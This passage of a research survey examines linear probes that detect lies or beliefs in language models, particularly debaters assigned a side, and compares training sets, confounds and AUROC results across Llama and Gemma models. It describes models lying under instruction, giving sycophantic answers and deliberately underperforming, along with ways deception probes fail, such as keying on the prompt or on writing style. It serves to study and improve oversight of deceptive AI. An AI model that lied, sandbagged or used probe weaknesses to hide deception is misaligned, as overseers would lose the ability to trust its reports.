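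Separating the two is difficult partly because what a model says is almost the only evidence of what it believes. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something that helps predict what a system will do, given what it wants. An observer can often guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions. What a language model wants is also uncertain, and if it only converses, its only actions are producing more text. In a debate, the model's aim is clearer because it has been told to win, but that aim fully explains its arguments, so they provide very little evidence about its beliefs.

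Behavioural tests answer some of these doubts. When a model fine-tuned on a persona stops defending the aether under mild pressure but keeps the accepted truths, the training probably did not replace its view of the world with the character's. There is stronger evidence of a changed belief when a model relies on a false claim in other reasoning, as models with emergent misalignment often did. But each test is itself a prompt, and "Many experts disagree" may lead the model to answer as an assistant. The tests can show whether an answer stays the same across many contexts, which is all the working definition of a default belief requires, but they can't reveal a belief that exists apart from every context.

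Smith and colleagues also suggest a way to evaluate detectors without deciding which statements are lies. In a game that rewards lying, the researcher gives one player access to the detector and measures whether that player wins more often. They mention debate as a possible setting. A judge could decide some debates with the probe's readings and some without. The readings should help the judge if the probe follows the truth, but not if it follows only the assigned side, because then both debaters would look sincere.

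Being assigned a side can change what people believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions that randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. The debaters' factual beliefs moved towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in that side's position. These effects persisted after an hour of debate and when the researchers increased the payment for accurate answers tenfold. An earlier working paper on these competitions, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), reports that the shift happened before the debate began.

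Language models may not share people's motives for convincing themselves, but the result is still a reason not to treat every effect of the assigned side as a fault in the probe. If a model's answer moves towards its assigned side, and the change persists after the role ends and affects its answers to related questions, a belief probe's reading should move too.

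## Training probes on cases where instruction and truth conflict

The controls described so far test a probe after training. A researcher can also change the training data so that the instruction doesn't help the probe predict the label. The researcher includes prompts that tell the model to give a false answer, fills in the model's reply once with the false answer and once with the true one, and labels each reply by whether it is true.

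### Why conflicting examples change the weights

Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first, t, is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second, c, is 1 if the answer follows the instruction and −1 if it doesn't. The probe's score is a weighted sum of t and c. If every training prompt asks for the truth, t and c are always equal, so training can determine only the sum of the two weights.

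These three probes all give a true answer a score of 4 when the instruction asks for it. The losses are those of logistic regression:

| Weight on truth | Weight on instruction | Loss when the instruction asks for the truth | Score of a true answer when the instruction forbids it | Loss on that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | −2 | 2.13 |

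Ordinary examples can't distinguish these probes, but on an example where instruction and truth conflict, the last probe's loss is about 100 times the first's. Training on such examples therefore moves weight from the instruction to truth.

Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. On ordinary data, this determines how the probe divides weight between truth and the instruction, but it doesn't necessarily favour truth. The penalty favours whichever entry varies most, because a smaller weight on that entry has the same effect on the score. If c took the values 3 and −3, the smallest weights that give a score of 4 would be 0.4 on truth and 1.2 on the instruction. A true answer that broke the instruction would then score 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2.

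If half of the training examples are conflicting, obedience to the instruction doesn't predict whether a statement is true. If all of them were, every true statement would disobey the instruction, and the probe could learn to treat disobedience as a sign of truth. If a third were, obedience would still predict the truth label two times out of three, and a regularised probe would keep a little weight on it.

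### Probes trained to read the instruction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two influential probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). For the first, they presented the same factual statement as the model's response twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. They labeled each copy honest or deceptive according to its prompt. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the training also leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The training data might therefore include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

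Truth therefore doesn't vary between the two classes, and the instruction is what the probe learns to predict rather than a confound. Such a probe can detect lies only if the model's state when it is told to deceive resembles its state when it lies for other reasons.

Natarajan and colleagues regard this as detecting an intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Detecting intent may be useful in a deployed assistant, but whoever runs a debate already knows the debater's instructions.

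In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before two crashes. The probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may classify telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. It could similarly misclassify a debater's reply that concedes the point.

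Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' second training set uses short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The replies are honest or deceptive, so a probe trained on them could learn something about truth. But the scenario indicates which kind of reply to expect, so the probe could equally learn to recognise situations that call for lying.

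*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* shows how completely a probe can rely on the prompt. Between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive contained correct answers, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the probe separated honest examples from successful lies with an AUROC of 1.000 and from failed lies with an AUROC of 0.998. The probe also failed when the model wrote like a pirate or a poet. Adding four styles to the training data raised its average AUROC on four unseen styles to 0.983, but the labels still followed the prompt, so the added data may only have made the probe better at detecting the prompt across styles.

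### How these detectors fare across kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to compare lie detectors across six scenarios, covering lies that a prompt requests and lies that models learn in fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that *Liars' Bench* found near-chance balanced accuracy in many of these settings, both for the instruction-trained probe and for a method that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions.

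Natarajan and colleagues tested the instruction-trained probe on ten datasets from *Liars' Bench* and elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a *Liars' Bench* game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on lies told under pressure about known facts. Training on prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on those lies to 0.697, but the researchers chose that probe by its results on the same data. The best single probe for all ten datasets averaged 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the original.

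Some of these failures may come from errors in the labels. Cooney and colleagues checked a part of *Liars' Bench* where models face pressure to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. Another model reviewed the answer key and disagreed with it on 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest.

A probe's results also depend on the threshold for calling a reply a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of role-play lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies, and correcting this lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. On their own models trained to lie, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, but its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies above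 honest replies, but the threshold no longer separated them.

### Personas that deny basic facts

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of training sets. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to play 15 characters who reject well-known facts. Five come from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five from history, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompts were short ("You are a staunch flat-earther.") and contained no instructions on how to answer and no description of what the character believes about the facts in question.

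Each model answered 1,486 yes/no questions once as the ordinary assistant and once in character, always in a full sentence. The models wrote all 8,916 responses themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues had supplied the statements that their historical characters judged.

If each answer keeps its own prompt, the prompt reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers under the character's prompt, a test they call shared-persona prefill. In this test, the true answer is also the less likely one, and it goes against the role.

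They then separated three features that might stand in for truth:

- In the likelihood test, the model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers and a history of mostly wrong replies, which makes another wrong reply more likely than a right one.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13. The prompt adds that the reply needn't agree with her.
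- The compliance test is the formatting task described earlier. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replies "(13)", which is right, or "[11]", which obeys.

The paper counts eight earlier probes, and its results add a version of the plain truth probe adapted to chat. These are the AUROCs on Llama:

| What the training data contrasts | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
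|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, fitted without labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
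| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Facts plus conflicting instructions (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

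Probes trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two training sets give different results. The instruction-trained probe falls below chance when both answers share a prompt, as expected if it responds to the prompt. The role-play probe's performance falls much less, so it has evidently learned something about the replies themselves, but it still favors obedient wrong answers in the compliance test.

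Keeping the label out of the prompt isn't enough either. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt was trained on both honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts. Sharing the persona prompt hardly affects it, but it has one of the worst compliance scores. In its training data, the honest reply was presumably also the one that did what the user wanted.

The compliance failures vary more on the other models. On Gemma 3, the same kind of probe scored 0.989 for compliance, and on Gemma 4 the role-play probe scored 0.795. The same training data can produce a probe that detects compliance in one model but not in another, so a researcher has to repeat the test on the model that will debate.

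Von Klinski and colleagues also checked whether the probes failed because the true answers hadn't been written under the persona prompt. They placed both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answers were out of place instead. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better than under the persona prompt, and the "did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991. These probes can therefore still work on text from another context when the prompt favours the true answer.

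### Adding instructions that demand the false answer

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, trained on facts about city locations, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. Two-thirds of its training data consists of plain statements and their negations, which the researchers insert as the model's reply to a request for a fact. The other third consists of yes/no questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers include both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as true.

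In all three models, the wrong answer that followed the instruction received more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers. The true answer to a forced question was therefore the less likely one as well as the one that broke the instruction.

The training data contains no personas, so testing the probe with personas is fairer than testing it on the compliance task, which the researchers designed the training data to help it pass. Under the shared persona prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 3, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored higher, at 0.934.

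The conflicting examples don't deserve all the credit for these scores. The researchers changed the plain-text truth probe one step at a time on Llama:

| Version of the probe | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the marker that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Conflicting instructions added, same two topics | 0.975 | 1.000 |

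Moving the reading position produced most of the gain on personas, while the conflicting examples produced nearly all of the gain on compliance. The conflicting examples seem to matter more on Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe without them scored 0.215 under the shared persona prompt. The final version scored 0.988, but it also had the third topic.

The choice of layer exposes another weakness of the instruction-trained probe. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which each probe did best on held-out examples from its own training set. In Llama, this was layer 20 for the new probe but layer 4 for the one trained on honest and dishonest instructions, apparently because a very early layer is enough to tell two prompts apart. The researchers instead used layer 22 for the instruction-trained probe, which they chose using role-play data. Moving from layer 4 to layer 22 raised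 that probe's AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 when each answer kept its own prompt, but slightly lowered it from 0.472 to 0.438 under the shared persona prompt.

If the instruction predicts the label in both the training and validation examples, tuning on the validation set will select whichever layer represents the instruction most clearly. Both sets therefore have to include examples where the instruction and the truth conflict.

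The new probe did worst on the fictional characters in all three models. On Gemma 3, its AUROC was 0.693 for a wizard from the world of *Harry Potter*. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. This is a problem for debates such as Khan and colleagues', where the correct answer is true only within a science-fiction story.

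### Which kinds of truth transfer

A probe trained on conflicts about chemical symbols may not detect other kinds of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far probes transfer, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four and on some existing tests of strategic lying.

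The probe failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first contains sycophantic lies. The model answers a science question, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and favours a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the researchers count the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so the probe can't identify lies by detecting agreement. Llama switched on only 8.5% of questions.

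The prompts in the second dataset instruct the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true and false statements follow. Ying and colleagues count the true statements here as lies because the user expects false ones.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Poor transfer between two kinds of lie therefore shows only that training on one kind didn't find a direction that covers both; one may still exist. Ying and colleagues argue that general and specialised directions coexist. After removing the general ones from the activations, they could still find others that worked on one kind of statement and were near chance on the rest.

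In the dishonesty dataset, labels follow the instruction and contradict the truth, whereas von Klinski and colleagues label their conflicting examples by truth. The two kinds of data therefore push a probe in opposite directions. A probe that does well on both ordinary facts and the dishonesty dataset can't be tracking truth alone, so this success doesn't establish that it detects belief. If someone used it on a debater assigned the wrong answer, it might classify that answer as true because the debater was assigned to defend it.

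Training a model to act as a chat assistant also affects how well probes transfer. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth (all but ethics) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar change in how closely the directions aligned, but only when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily. Debaters are normally chat models, and adopting a user's answer is in some ways like adopting an assigned one, so a probe trained on plain facts may work less well on them.

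Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. Most of the variation in their data lay along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192, so two probes can differ in thousands of entries that hardly affect any score. Their alternative weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(**w**₁, **w**₂) = **w**₁ · Σ**w**₂ / √[(**w**₁ · Σ**w**₁)(**w**₂ · Σ**w**₂)]

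This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Probes for definitions and for facts about the world had a cosine similarity near zero, yet transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. The cosine of −0.003 that Sturgeon and colleagues found between their truth and endorsement directions is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seemed.

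### A confound missing from the training data

Each conflicting example tests only the features that it sets against truth. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, scoring 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but it scored only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Something other than those three features was reversing its rankings, and the researchers conclude that further confounds probably remain. Lampinen and colleagues' probe also reversed in longer conversations, even though they had trained it with opposite-day examples.

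The new probe's training data contains no arguments for the false answer, an obvious difference from a debate. The system prompt requires the answer "No", and the reply is "No" with no defense of it. In the earlier notation, training on such data does not push **w** to be perpendicular to **v**, the direction for the argued side.

How far a probe generalises depends on what the researcher holds out:

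| Held-out condition | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Give the wrong answer" instead of "always answer No" | The probe doesn't depend on one phrase |
| New kind of conflict | A formatting rule that only the wrong answer follows | It can look past instructions of more than one kind |
| Unseen role | A flat-earther, when no flat-earther appeared in training | It can look past what the speaker is supposed to think |
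| Actual argument | A consultant's 300-word case for the wrong answer | It can look past a case the model has just made |

The new probe has passed the second and third of these tests, but only in single exchanges. Mallen and colleagues also held out a condition by training probes on Alice's prompts and testing them on Bob's, but Bob's prompts didn't require arguing for a side either.

To run the last test, a researcher would fix the probe's weights, layer and threshold before looking at any debate. They would then run a side swap on questions unrelated to the training topics and read the probe after the assignment and after each speech. The probe generalises if it still ranks the true answer higher on most of the disagreement cases, with a truth effect close to its neutral margin. If the margins are positive after the assignment but negative after the first speech, training on conflicting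 instructions has prepared the probe for the instruction to argue a side but not for the speech that follows.

A researcher whose probe fails could add debates to the training data. Running each debate with the sides swapped as well makes the assigned answer false in exactly half the runs, so instruction and truth conflict as often as they agree. Where the model's default belief differs from the ground truth, the labels would have to follow the belief. The researcher could then no longer test the probe on those debates or on new ones with the same prompts. The test might instead use consultancies, where the model has no opponent and answers a judge's questions, or a way of assigning the side that was left out of training.
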